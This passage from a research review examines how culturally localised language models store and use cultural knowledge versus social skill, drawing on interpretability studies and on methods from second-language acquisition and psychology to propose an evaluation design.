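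Stating the country made a model's stories more alike and, as rated by GPT-4o, more stereotypical. Steered stories were less stereotypical than these in four of the five languages and more faithful to the culture in four of the five, though the margins of error are wide.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built their vectors from more interpretable parts, the "features" of a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and people can often tell what a feature responds to. Khanuja and colleagues ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through three models and kept the features that best predicted the country. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature responds to olives and olive oil and is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responds to tea and is active for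 18 of the 22 countries. Features in early layers mostly respond to words such as "Indian", while those in later layers respond to cuisine, institutions and politics.

They used these features to measure which countries Gemma defaults to in creative writing. When the prompt didn't specify a country, 33% of its responses were closest to the pattern for the United States and 27% to the pattern for the United Kingdom.

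Khanuja and colleagues then steered the model towards a country and had two language models compare the steered responses with responses to prompts that named the country. Steering won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. It won 53% and lost 17% on whether the response contained less common cultural content. They conclude that the models often have such knowledge and need better methods to elicit it, although this varies between cultures. For Thailand, steering won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3. For Egypt, it won 5 and lost 11, but when the prompt also named the country, it won 13 and lost 5.

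The comparison is biased towards steering, because the researchers set the strength for each country at the lowest value that gave a higher cultural score than stating the country did. Steering's wins on faithfulness therefore partly result from this choice. The judges were also rating creative writing, so a story about a boy and his kite could gain marks for Thai food and place names even if no one in it behaved as a Thai person would.

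### How a culture comes into focus

Even when a question names the country, a model may need many layers to settle on it. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a separate decoder for each layer of a model, each one a language model that describes that layer's hidden states in words. They took the hidden states from the instruction "Answer with a single term" rather than from the question, so that a decoder could not simply repeat the question.

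In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which snacks people eat at shopping malls in South Korea. At layers 10 to 14 of the model's 32, the decoders' descriptions referred to snacks in Japan. They referred to Korean snacks at layer 18 and to hotteok, a filled pancake and the model's eventual answer, at layer 22. The order was similar across many questions, with the topic first, then the culture, then the answer.

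The decoders first named the right culture at layer 12.8 on average for China and 13.2 for the United States, but at 18.4 for Azerbaijan and 21.9 for Algeria. Before that, they often named the wider region, such as North Africa, or a culture that seemed to serve as the model's default. This default was Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma 3 4B. Other studies found an American default, but the Llama result shows that a model can have a different one.

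A decoder is itself a language model, so it may fill gaps with guesses. Yu and colleagues found that the decoded explanations were more similar to the model's later explanation of its answer than text decoded from unrelated science questions was. This shows that the decoders pick up something about the question, but not that the model was considering Japan at layer 10. If the method is sound, it could be used to test localisation, because a model that assumes Algeria by default should settle on Algeria much earlier than its base model does.

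### Knowledge that a false claim overrides

*The Culture Within* examines what happens to a model's cultural knowledge when the prompt contradicts it. Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries and come from descriptions in the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The true norm is not to open gifts immediately, and the contradictory norm is to do so. The model either chooses between two actions or gives advice in its own words. The next table shows how often two judge models found this advice in line with the true norm.

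| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Qwen-3.5-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted five English-speaking countries better than the other 70 by 22 to 26 points. Naming the country cut this difference to between 7 and 9 points. The researchers measured how far naming a country moved the model's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, as one would expect if the models default to something close to an American setting. The further a country's name moved the hidden state, the more the advice improved, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across countries.

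Models chose the right conduct more often than they recommended it. When only the country was named, they chose the right action in 76–87% of cases. In scenarios where a model chose correctly, its open-ended advice was also right 65% of the time for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen. Much of this shortfall came from omissions. For example, when asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks. The answer was socially acceptable but incomplete, because it left out family, which was the norm in question.

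The researchers tested whether a contradictory norm removes a model's knowledge or overrides it. They first sorted the scenarios by whether the model gave the right advice from the country alone. They then added the contradictory norm and blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in the text, so that the answer could not use the norm. They blocked it either in every layer or only in a narrow band, layers 12–15 in Llama and 18–23 in Gemma.

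| Right advice despite a contradictory norm | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Right from the country alone:* no intervention | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Norm blocked in the narrow band | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| *Wrong from the country alone:* no intervention | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Norm blocked in the narrow band | 20.0 | 28.9 |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 13.9 | 25.8 |

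Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so there the researchers replaced the hidden states of the norm's words with averages from the description of the situation. On scenarios that Qwen had answered correctly when given only the country, the share of correct advice rose from 53% to 93%. They conclude that the models keep their knowledge of the country but do not use it when the prompt contradicts it.

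The conclusion is sound, but the rows for all layers add little to it. A prompt cannot erase anything from a model's weights, and hiding a sentence in every layer is almost the same as deleting it. Over the whole sample, Llama gave the right advice in 58.0% of cases with the norm hidden and in 58.8% when the prompt had never contained it. The results for the narrow band are more informative. Blocking four of Llama's 32 layers achieved 73% of the full effect, while blocking a later band did not help at all. True norms take effect at the same depth as contradictory ones, so the models seem to process a claim about a country in the same way whether or not it is correct.

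The way the prompt presented the claim mattered far more. When the prompt attributed the contradictory norm to a guide to local customs, the share of correct advice fell to between 5% and 8% in all three models. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, it rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept a contradictory norm, apparently because it gave them a place to attribute the custom to.

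These results support one premise of the skill explanation, that a model can store the relevant fact and still act against it. But the models here lacked the ability to weigh a stated claim against their stored knowledge, which differs from the social judgement Lv and colleagues had in mind.

### Are facts and conduct stored apart?

If facts and skills occupied separate parts of a network, researchers could check which part localisation changes. Earlier research found that some parts specialise in recalling facts. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward module, also called an MLP, which processes each token separately. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues showed that these modules can act as memories, where a pattern in the input retrieves stored content. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues traced individual facts to a few neurons in the deep layers of BERT, an early language model, and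 Kevin Meng and colleagues also linked factual recall to the feed-forward modules.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to culture. They gave each neuron a score,

score = n × ∂P(correct answer) / ∂n,

where n is the neuron's activation and the second factor is how fast the probability of the correct answer changes with n. The product estimates how much that probability would drop if the neuron were silent. They calculated the scores on multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries and subtracted each neuron's score on the same items without the question. They also removed neurons that merely respond to country names. To find these, they used short reading exercises, such as one about which of two countries a student went to for an internship.

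The remaining "culture-general" neurons make up less than 1% of the total and lie mostly in feed-forward modules in the early and middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues then silenced them in six models. The next table, based on their published scores, shows how much of their above-chance accuracy the models lost.

| Test | Content | Loss of above-chance accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Everyday facts on education, family and holidays | 70 |
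| CulturalBench | Cultural facts | 38 |
| NormAd | Whether behaviour is acceptable in a country | 33 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 15 |

Silencing the neurons lowered accuracy much more on BLEnD, which tests facts, than on NormAd, which tests etiquette. This was expected, because the researchers had picked the neurons using other BLEnD questions in the same format. On CulturalBench, which also tests facts, the loss was only slightly larger than on NormAd. The two abilities therefore appear to rely on many of the same neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this further by setting aside the neurons that scored high on NormAd itself. Silencing the rest still lowered accuracy on NormAd, and they infer that the same neurons can encode both knowledge and values.

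Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons that matter for a single country. Silencing the neurons for Mexico reduced accuracy most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain. The pattern was less clear for etiquette, and they suggest that country-specific neurons contain less information about manners than about facts.

Another of their analyses seems to conflict with the idea of a cultural switch. A neuron that signalled that a question was about culture should help with most cultural questions, but the highest-scoring one in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 29% of those the model answered confidently. The top neuron for Iran helped with 38% of the questions about Iran. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that such neurons store particular concepts rather than general control signals. However, every question in BLEnD names its country, and the researchers had removed neurons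 that respond to country names, so they may have removed parts of a switch. A steering vector also changes many numbers at once, so no single neuron has to carry the whole signal.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, reached different conclusions about where such neurons are. They ran four models on text from six cultures, including idioms, survey statements, literature and examples of politeness, and recorded how often each neuron was active for each culture. They then converted these frequencies into shares q that add up to 1 and calculated

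entropy = −Σ q(culture) × log q(culture).

A neuron's entropy is low when it is active almost only for one culture. Subtracting the neurons specific to each culture's language left 57% of the culture neurons. Most were in the upper layers, and none was common to all six cultures. Silencing a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on its predictions for the other cultures.

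When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated this procedure on Gemma 3 12B, they did not find the same concentration in the upper layers, and silencing the neurons barely changed accuracy on cultural questions. They suspect that the method finds neurons that respond to a culture's typical wording. Such neurons would help a model predict the next word of a Persian proverb without helping it answer a question about Iran. If so, the neurons might help a localised model sound local, which is part of what users notice, but neither study tested conversation.

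The disagreement illustrates a general limit of this research. Researchers count a neuron as cultural if silencing it lowers some score, so the neurons they identify depend on the score they use. To answer a NormAd item, a model must read a story, recall a custom, compare the two and give a verdict, and a neuron may affect the result by helping with any of these steps. A component that changes behaviour therefore need not correspond to a psychological category such as declarative knowledge or procedural competence.

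The evidence suggests that networks handle stored facts and facts given in the prompt partly through different components. In the experiments by Yamamoto and colleagues, silencing feed-forward neurons reduced the recall of cultural facts much more than silencing attention neurons did. In *The Culture Within*, a norm stated in the prompt reached the answer through attention. Both cases involve facts, so this division does not match the one between knowing a custom and acting on it.

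### Before and after fine-tuning

The most useful evidence about localisation would compare a model's internals before and after cultural training. *The Culture Within* makes this comparison, although the training covered 67 countries at once. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,984 scenarios that gave only the country, with target answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from the documented norm. They held out eight other countries.

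| Right advice from the country alone | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in the training, before → after | 58.6 → 70.4 | 63.9 → 73.9 | 73.7 → 78.2 |
| Countries left out, before → after | 60.2 → 67.0 | 62.5 → 70.5 | 73.7 → 77.3 |

Between 58% and 80% of the improvement also appeared for countries left out of the training. Facts about the 67 countries can explain this only to the extent that neighbouring countries have similar customs. More probably, the models learned either to recommend a definite local custom instead of their usual advice, which would fit the default explanation, or to write in the style of the example answers, which would fit the style explanation.

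The same training made the models easier to mislead. When the prompt contained a contradictory norm, training reduced Llama's share of correct advice for the training countries from 17% to 6%, and Qwen's from 41% to 15%. Fine-tuning a model on local customs could therefore make it better at answering from memory but worse at detecting errors in a user's prompt or a retrieved document.

A second version of the training added examples with values, true norms and contradictory norms. When the norm was contradictory, the example answer corrected it before giving advice. After this training, the models gave the right advice despite a contradictory norm more often, in 85% to 93% of cases, and did so just as often for the countries left out. To find what had changed inside the models, the researchers measured how well the hidden state distinguishes contradictory norms from true ones, on a scale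 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before training, Llama scored 0.69, Gemma 0.67 and Qwen 0.85. The first version of the training raised these scores by at most 0.05, and the second raised them to between 0.94 and 0.98. The second version also reduced the stated norm's influence on the answer.

Training clearly changed how the models use cultural information more than it changed what they know, since the new resistance extended to countries the training did not cover. It also made the models follow true norms 5 to 7 points less often and made them less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario, such as a host who wants a guest to do something unusual.

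## Methods from psychology and language learning

Researchers cannot yet tell from a network's internals whether its knowledge of facts is separate from its conduct. Those who study people have even less access to the mechanism, so they give the same people several tests, some favouring stated knowledge and others favouring skill, and compare the scores.

Language learners are a close parallel to localised models. An adult who studied English at school may know when a verb takes an *-s* and still say "he live with his friend". A native speaker adds the *-s* without fail but may be unable to give the rule. Linguists distinguish explicit knowledge, which a learner is aware of and can usually state, from implicit knowledge, which a learner uses by feel. These correspond roughly to declarative knowledge and procedural competence.

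### Five tests of the same grammar

Ellis (2005), in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language*, tested 17 points of English grammar, such as plural endings and question tags, in five ways:

- **Imitation.** Participants heard a statement, which might contain an error, and said whether they agreed with it. They then repeated it in correct English. Having to form an opinion drew their attention away from the grammar.
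- **Free speech.** They read a story twice and retold it aloud within three minutes.
- **Timed judgement.** They decided whether written sentences were grammatical, with between 1.8 and 6.24 seconds for each.
- **Untimed judgement.** They judged the same sentences again with no time limit.
- **Rule knowledge.** They chose which of four rules explained an error, and identified grammatical features such as prepositions in a text.

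Ellis expected the first three tests to depend mainly on implicit knowledge and the last two mainly on explicit knowledge. He did not expect any test to depend on only one kind, because people use whatever knowledge they have.

| Test | 20 native speakers (%) | 91 learners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 94 | 51 |
| Free speech | 99 | 72 |
| Timed judgement | 80 | 54 |
| Untimed judgement | 96 | 82 |
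| Rule knowledge | 57 | 53 |

Native speakers scored far higher than the learners on imitation but barely higher on knowledge of rules. The learners also scored 28 points higher when they judged the same sentences without a time limit, presumably because they had time to apply rules. But some of that difference has other causes. Ellis counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer, whereas guessing would have scored about 50%, since half the sentences were correct. The learners had also seen the sentences once before they took the untimed test.

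Ellis then applied principal component analysis, the method Saito and colleagues used on Japanese models, to the learners' scores. The first component accounted for 58% of the variation and the second for 16%. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.82, so it accounted for less variation than a single test would. Researchers often discard such components, but Ellis kept this one because he had designed the tests to measure two things.

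The pattern became clearer when he counted only the ungrammatical sentences from the untimed test. Each test then correlated at 0.76 or more with the component he had predicted for it, and at less than 0.3 with the other. But he made this change after seeing the correlations, so the result is a weaker test of his prediction. The learners' own reports of whether they had used a rule or gone by feel are better evidence. Learners who said they used rules more often also scored higher on rule knowledge (a correlation of 0.37), but their scores in imitation and free speech were no different.

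### One factor or two?

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which tests measure which factor, then check how well that model reproduces the data. Three later studies using this method supported Ellis's two factors. Vafaee and Kachinske (2019), in *The Inadequate Use of Confirmatory Factor Analysis in Second Language Acquisition Validation*, reanalysed all three and compared the two-factor models with simpler ones.

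In two of the studies, the explicit and implicit factors correlated at nearly 0.9, and a one-factor model fitted about as well as the two-factor model. One of these studies had only 30 participants, which is hardly enough to distinguish the models. The third study used Ellis's own data. A plain one-factor model fitted those data much worse than the two-factor model, but it fitted exactly as well once Vafaee and Kachinske allowed the untimed judgements and the rule test to correlate beyond what the single factor explained.

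The match is exact because the two models imply the same pattern of correlations among the five tests, so these data cannot be used to choose between them. The two untimed tests do have something in common, but it could be explicit knowledge or just the similarity of the exercises, since both involve thinking without time pressure about what is wrong with a sentence. Similarly, if language models' scores on several multiple-choice quizzes rise and fall together, the common factor may be cultural knowledge or skill at multiple choice.

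Researchers also dispute whether fast performance reflects implicit knowledge at all. *Using New Measures of Implicit L2 Knowledge to Study the Interface* (Suzuki, 2015) aimed to distinguish implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge that practice has made automatic. A learner who has drilled a rule for years may apply it quickly enough to use it even under a time limit. *Comparing Elicited Imitation and Word Monitoring as Measures of Implicit Knowledge* (Suzuki and DeKeyser, 2015) raises a similar doubt about elicited imitation.

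In *Validating Grammaticality Judgment Tests*, Vafaee, Suzuki and Kachinske (2016) added two reaction-time tests to timed and untimed grammaticality judgements. In self-paced reading, a person reveals a sentence one word at a time, and slowing down after an error shows sensitivity to it. In word monitoring, a person listens for a particular word and presses a button on hearing it, and an error just before the word delays the response. Of the 20 statistical models they compared, the best put both kinds of judgement on one factor with rule knowledge and the reaction-time tests on another. The two factors correlated at only 0.26.

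Godfroid and Kim (2021), in *The Contributions of Implicit-Statistical Learning Aptitude to Implicit Second-Language Knowledge*, gave 131 people nine grammar tests and four tests of how well they pick up patterns without instruction. One of the four, which measures how much people speed up when responding to a sequence with a hidden regularity, predicted scores on the timed grammar tests. Timed grammar tests therefore seem to draw at least partly on implicit learning.

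This second dispute matters less for localised models than for linguistics, because a model with a reliable habit has procedural competence in the sense used here, even if the habit began as a stated rule. But the dispute is a reason not to infer from a quick, fitting reply that facts played no part in learning it.

### What could replace time pressure

A deadline has no effect on a standard language model, because the model does the same amount of computation for each token however long the experimenter waits. The nearest equivalent is to prevent it from reasoning in writing before it replies. The model then cannot write out the steps of noting that the host is Iranian, recalling the custom and working out what follows. It can still combine facts within its layers, as the decoded Korean snack example from *CulTrace* suggests. A model trained to reason may also do worse at everything without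 written reasoning, so an experimenter needs to measure the drop on questions unrelated to culture as well.

Another possible method is to add a competing task. Psychologists use up people's working memory by asking them to remember a string of digits while they do something else. There is little reason to assume that a model has the same bottleneck, but a second task can still direct it towards content and away from manners, as the opinion question did in Ellis's imitation test. For example, an experimenter could give a model a stilted dialogue in which a guest in Tehran accepts the first offer of tea, ask when the guest's train leaves, and then ask for a more natural version of the dialogue. A model with a feel for taarof might add the missing refusal without being asked.

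Long conversations test a model in a different way. It might have to keep using the right form of address for 40 turns while helping an elderly neighbour with a lease. If it lapses, it may have lost track of the social relationship or simply of the earlier text. Adding an arbitrary requirement, such as ending every message with the date, would help distinguish the two. If the model keeps adding the date but starts addressing the neighbour too familiarly, poor memory is not the whole explanation.

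Reaction times have a better counterpart in the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies. In the taarof scenarios, an employee should decline coffee from the boss, but a chief executive should accept tea from an employee. An experimenter could calculate

sensitivity = [log P(decline) − log P(accept)] when the boss offers − [log P(decline) − log P(accept)] when the employee offers.

Using the same two replies in both scenes cancels any general preference for one wording. A positive result means that the model adjusts to rank, and the test does not require asking it about etiquette. In 2023 Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy showed that asking a language model about a sentence can give different results from reading its probabilities directly. However, many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, and a model may assign a higher probability to the right reply without ever producing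 it in a full conversation.

Other methods transfer less well to language models. *Measuring implicit and explicit knowledge in second language research* (Rebuschat, 2013) reviews three ways of testing whether knowledge is conscious: asking people afterwards what they noticed, comparing direct with indirect tests, and having people report the basis or certainty of each answer. The first and third rely on self-report. If a model is asked whether it used a rule or a feeling, its reply may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Comparing direct with indirect tests avoids this problem.

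### Judging politeness and producing it

Most research on the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge concerns grammar. Roever points out in *Testing of L2 pragmatics* that researchers have paid very little attention to this distinction in pragmatics, and *The measurement of implicit and explicit knowledge* (Ellis and Roever, 2018) calls for suitable tests.

The traditional instrument is the discourse-completion task. It describes a situation in writing, such as asking a professor for more time to finish an essay, and leaves a blank for what the person would say. *Validation of a web-based test of ESL pragmalinguistics* (2006) used these tasks to test speech acts, including requests and apologies, and multiple-choice questions to test implied meanings and routine phrases. The test had 36 items, and 267 learners took it. The paper describes the multiple-choice questions as measuring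 "offline knowledge", which people can apply outside the flow of a conversation.

In a role play, the learner has to respond to another person in real time. For example, a professor may offer a two-day extension when the student needs a week, and the student has to decide at once whether to ask for more time. A written task allows time to plan and revise, and usually ends after one turn, so a learner can do well on it by recalling a textbook phrase.

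By this standard, many tests that give a language model a role are discourse-completion tasks. The taarof benchmark and most conversation items in FACET, for example, call for only one reply. A model produces text in either kind of task, so the difference between speech and writing disappears, and the tasks differ only in whether the model has to respond to moves it could not predict.

In *Measuring Second Language Pragmatic Competence*, Ellis, Roever and colleagues (2024) developed a pragmatics battery with both kinds of test. It tests metapragmatic knowledge (what learners can say about appropriate language), irony and social variables. It also includes an imitation test for hedging, which means softening a statement with words such as "perhaps", and role plays with and without a partner. The battery would be a natural model for testing localised systems, although its factor analysis needs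 the same check for equivalent explanations as the grammar studies.

Language learners can be better at judging politeness than at producing it, or the reverse. Dale Koike argued in 1989 that beginners in Spanish often understand how polite a request should be but lack the grammar to make it that polite. Learners can also memorise a polite phrase and use it correctly long before they can explain when it is suitable.

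The clearest figures come from grammar, where Ellis describes examples of both patterns. Green and Hecht (1992) gave sentences with errors to 300 German students of English, who corrected 78% of the errors but could state the relevant rule for only 46%. Macrory and Stone (2000) found the opposite in British pupils learning the French perfect tense. The pupils understood the tense fairly well and usually included an auxiliary verb in written exercises, but tended to omit it in free production, except in memorised phrases beginning with *j'ai*. Macrory and Stone suggest that the pupils' understanding came from lessons about rules, and their free production from routines practised in class.

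According to the skill explanation, a localised model's conduct likewise comes from examples of people interacting. If that is right, training on dialogues should sometimes produce a model that behaves well in situations whose rules it cannot explain. Finding such a model would be stronger evidence for the skill explanation than the familiar case of a model that explains a rule and then breaks it, which shows only what general-purpose models lack.

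Overall command of the language complicates any such comparison. Roever, Shintani and colleagues report in *Proficiency effects on L2 pragmatics* that studies overwhelmingly find that proficiency contributes strongly to learners' pragmatics, though the size of the effect depends on the area tested and the measure used. A localised model that writes better Persian could therefore score higher on politeness in Persian without having a better sense of rank or obligation.

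### What one should do and what one would do

Employers and medical schools use situational judgement tests, which describe a problem and offer several responses. For instance, an applicant might read that a colleague has taken credit for their work in a meeting, then choose between objecting on the spot, speaking to the colleague later and telling a manager. Some tests instruct applicants to choose what they *should* do (a knowledge instruction), and others what they *would* do (a behavioural-tendency instruction).

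In 2007 Michael McDaniel and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies to find out whether the wording matters. Scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.35 when test-takers were asked what they should do, and at about 0.19 when they were asked what they would do. For agreeableness, a personality trait, the correlations were about 0.19 and 0.37. The test is thus more like an exam with the first wording and more like a personality questionnaire with the second. Both versions predicted job performance about equally well.

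The difference may depend on what is at stake. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,184 medical college applicants to one of the two instructions for the same test. Unlike earlier studies in which little was at stake, it found no important difference in performance. One likely reason is that applicants who want a place give the answer they think is best, even when asked what they would really do.

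Chatbots may resemble these applicants, because developers train them to give answers that people approve of. Changing "should" to "would" in a prompt may therefore reveal little about a model's habits. However, an experimenter can check a model's self-report against its behaviour by asking what a guest should do, asking what the model would do as the guest, and then running the scene 100 times to see what it does. If the two answers agree but the behaviour differs, the model has the relevant knowledge but predicts its own behaviour poorly.

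Researchers could also use McDaniel's approach to check what existing cultural tests measure. They could give a few dozen models the same situations under each instruction, along with a quiz on local facts and a set of role plays. If a supposed test of social skill correlates strongly with the quiz and weakly with the role plays, it mostly measures knowledge.

Situational judgement tests usually score only the response a person chooses, but people can choose badly because they misread the situation. Rockstuhl and colleagues (2015) first had people think aloud while taking a test, to find out what kinds of judgement they made about the situation. They then examined whether a score for judging the situation helps to predict job performance and helpfulness towards colleagues, beyond a score for judging the response. A model might be asked first what the taxi driver means by refusing the fare,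 and then what the passenger should say. A model that gets only the second question wrong has understood the courtesy but can't respond to it appropriately.

### What a dissociation proves

In FACET, some localised models stand out in conversation but not in accuracy. This is a single dissociation, in which one group does better on one test but no better on another. A single ability can produce this pattern if one test is easier than the other, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the tests measure different abilities.

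For regional questions, Zhang and colleagues used a formula in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a quiz has a difficulty of −2, a conversation test has a difficulty of 1, and localisation raises a model's single general ability from 1 to 2.

| Invented example | Quiz (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ability 1 | 95 | 50 |
| Localised model, ability 2 | 98 | 73 |

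The model improved by the same amount on the underlying scale for both tests, but it gained 23 points in conversation and only 3 on the quiz, where it was already close to the maximum score. With 100 quiz questions, the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 2.5 points, so a researcher would probably report that factual knowledge had not changed.

An unreliable test can also hide a difference between groups. The observed difference, in standard deviations, is on average the true difference multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. A true difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45 if the reliability is 0.81, as it was for Ellis's timed judgements, and to 0.25 if the reliability is 0.25.

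Both objections apply only weakly to Ellis's comparison of native speakers and learners, because the rule test had a reliability of 0.90 and neither group scored close to the ceiling. Even so, native speakers may have done no better than learners because few of them had studied grammatical terms, and that lack of study is weak evidence of how they produce sentences.

A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. H.M. learned to trace a star in a mirror but could not form new memories of events. Patients with Huntington's disease tend to have more difficulty learning motor skills than recognising things they have seen. The two patterns together cannot be explained by one task simply being harder than the other. The equivalent for localised models would be one model that improves only in factual knowledge and another that improves only in conversation.

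In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner objected that even this pattern can come from a single process, if more of that process helps one task and harms the other. On Persian customs, for example, Dorna2 got better at accepting correct conduct and much worse at rejecting breaches. A greater readiness to say yes explains most of both changes, so they don't show that the two tasks depend on separate skills.

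Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for what they called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. Here is an invented case with four versions of one model:

| Training | Facts (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 |
| Articles about customs | 75 | 50 |
| Local dialogues | 60 | 70 |
| Both | 75 | 70 |

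No single tendency can produce all four rows if each score can only rise, or only fall, as the tendency grows stronger. The first three rows form a double dissociation, but one tendency could still explain them. For example, articles might make the model explain more than the original model does, and dialogues might make it explain less. More explanation might then raise the facts score only above the original model's level, and lower the conversation score only up to that level. In the fourth row, training on both sources raised both scores, which would require the model to explain both more and less than the original.

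Such a result would show that at least two things vary, but it would not identify them. The second might be skill in applying local norms, or a warm manner that users in any country would like. Real scores also contain noise, so the differences would have to be large enough to persist across repeated runs and new test items.

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* that a language model may fail a reasoning task because of problems with reasoning, memory, attention or the coordination of these abilities. They propose a taxonomy of 14 areas of ability that separates the literal meaning of language from its use in social context and places cultural competence in a higher layer that coordinates simpler abilities. They base this arrangement largely on research on people and treat the links between abilities as hypotheses. One way to test these links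 in models would be to check whether training that improves one area leaves another unchanged.

### Process dissociation

In 1991, Larry Jacoby proposed estimating two processes from a single task instead of looking for a separate test to measure each one. The method compares a condition in which both processes lead to the same response with one in which they conflict.

In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and later complete word beginnings, such as *mot–* after studying *motel*. In the inclusion condition, they should use a word from the list if they can. In the exclusion condition, they should use any word that was *not* on the list. A person who consciously remembers *motel* can avoid it, but someone in whom the word merely comes to mind will write it by mistake. If R is the chance of controlled recollection and A the chance that the word comes to mind automatically, then

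inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = inclusion − exclusion, and then A = exclusion / (1 − R).

For taarof, the inclusion prompt could ask a model to reply as a polite Iranian guest. The exclusion prompt would present the same scene but ask for a reply that an Iranian host would *not* expect from a polite guest. In both conditions, the experimenter counts how often the model produces the customary refusal. Suppose the results are as follows:

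| Invented example | Inclusion | Exclusion | Controlled use, R | Automatic use, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Localised model | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

For the localised model, R = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and A = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Both models can use the custom deliberately to the same extent, but the localised one has a much stronger habit of following it. This result would count against the knowledge explanation. It would fit both the skill explanation and the default explanation, since a model that always assumes an Iranian setting would also refuse the tea out of habit.

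The estimates depend on the model's ability to follow the exclusion instruction. A model that handles "not" badly will keep refusing the tea and appear to have a strong habit. An experimenter could check that ability with a neutral task, such as asking for any colour except the usual colour of a banana.

Jacoby's equations also assume that the two processes are independent, which they may not be. A scene that is common in Persian text probably strengthens both deliberate knowledge and habit. Suppose that R and A are both 0.8 for half of the scenes and both 0.2 for the other half, so each averages 0.5. The overall inclusion rate is then 0.66 and the exclusion rate 0.16. From these rates, the equations give the correct value of 0.50 for R but only 0.32 for A. Estimating the two processes separately for common and rare scenes would reduce this error but require many more scenes.

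## An evaluation that could decide between the explanations

Process dissociation cannot separate skill from a changed default, so deciding between the four explanations requires more models and more conditions. The design proposed below combines methods that researchers already use, mostly in separate studies.

### A base model and a control

The localised model, its base model and a control all take the same test. The control is another copy of the base model, fine-tuned on conversations with no particular cultural content, such as advice on repairing a bicycle or planning a budget. The number of examples, the length of the replies and the training settings should match those used for the localised model.

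The control is necessary because any fine-tuning can change how a model answers, as the survey training by Adilazuarda and colleagues did. If a localised model beats its base but not the control, the local content probably made no difference.

The control should also learn from text in the same language, because better Persian can be mistaken for better knowledge of Iran. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models performed in the local language relative to English. On their ability scale, the five adapted models were 0.52 above the general models' average on regional questions and 0.35 above it on questions that need no local knowledge. About two thirds of the apparent gain in local knowledge could therefore come from better command of the language.

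Persian conversation almost always involves Persian manners, though. Even a bicycle mechanic in Tehran may engage in taarof over the bill. An experimenter could train the control on translated English conversations instead, but it would then learn Persian that sounds translated, and raters might mark it down for that. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native raters gave learners' emails lower marks than native speakers' rewritings of the same emails, even on qualities other than fluency. Six language models did the same without any information about the writers.

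One solution is to train both controls. The native control contains some local culture, so comparing against it understates the effect of cultural material, while comparing against the translated control probably overstates it. A model such as Doubao has no unlocalised counterpart, so only its developer could run the experiment, by training a second version without the Chinese conversations.

### Four forms of each norm

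The test covers every norm in four ways. The example here is the Iranian custom of playing down a compliment.

| Form | Example | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| State the norm | How should someone in Iran respond when a colleague praises their work? | The answer describes the custom in any wording |
| Recognise a breach | A colleague praises Reza's presentation, and Reza agrees that it was excellent. Does anything here go against local custom? | The model identifies Reza's reply |
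| Choose a response | Five replies for Reza, with the same content but ranging from proud to humble | The choice is one that native speakers accept |
| Produce a response | The model plays Reza, who needs to fix a date for the next meeting, and the colleague praises his presentation in passing | Reza plays down the praise |

The middle forms help locate a failure. A model may state the custom but fail to identify the breach in Reza's reply, which suggests that it doesn't recognise when the custom is relevant. Another may identify the breach and choose a modest reply, yet boast when it plays Reza and has to arrange a meeting. Each form needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model's earlier statement of the custom would be in its prompt.

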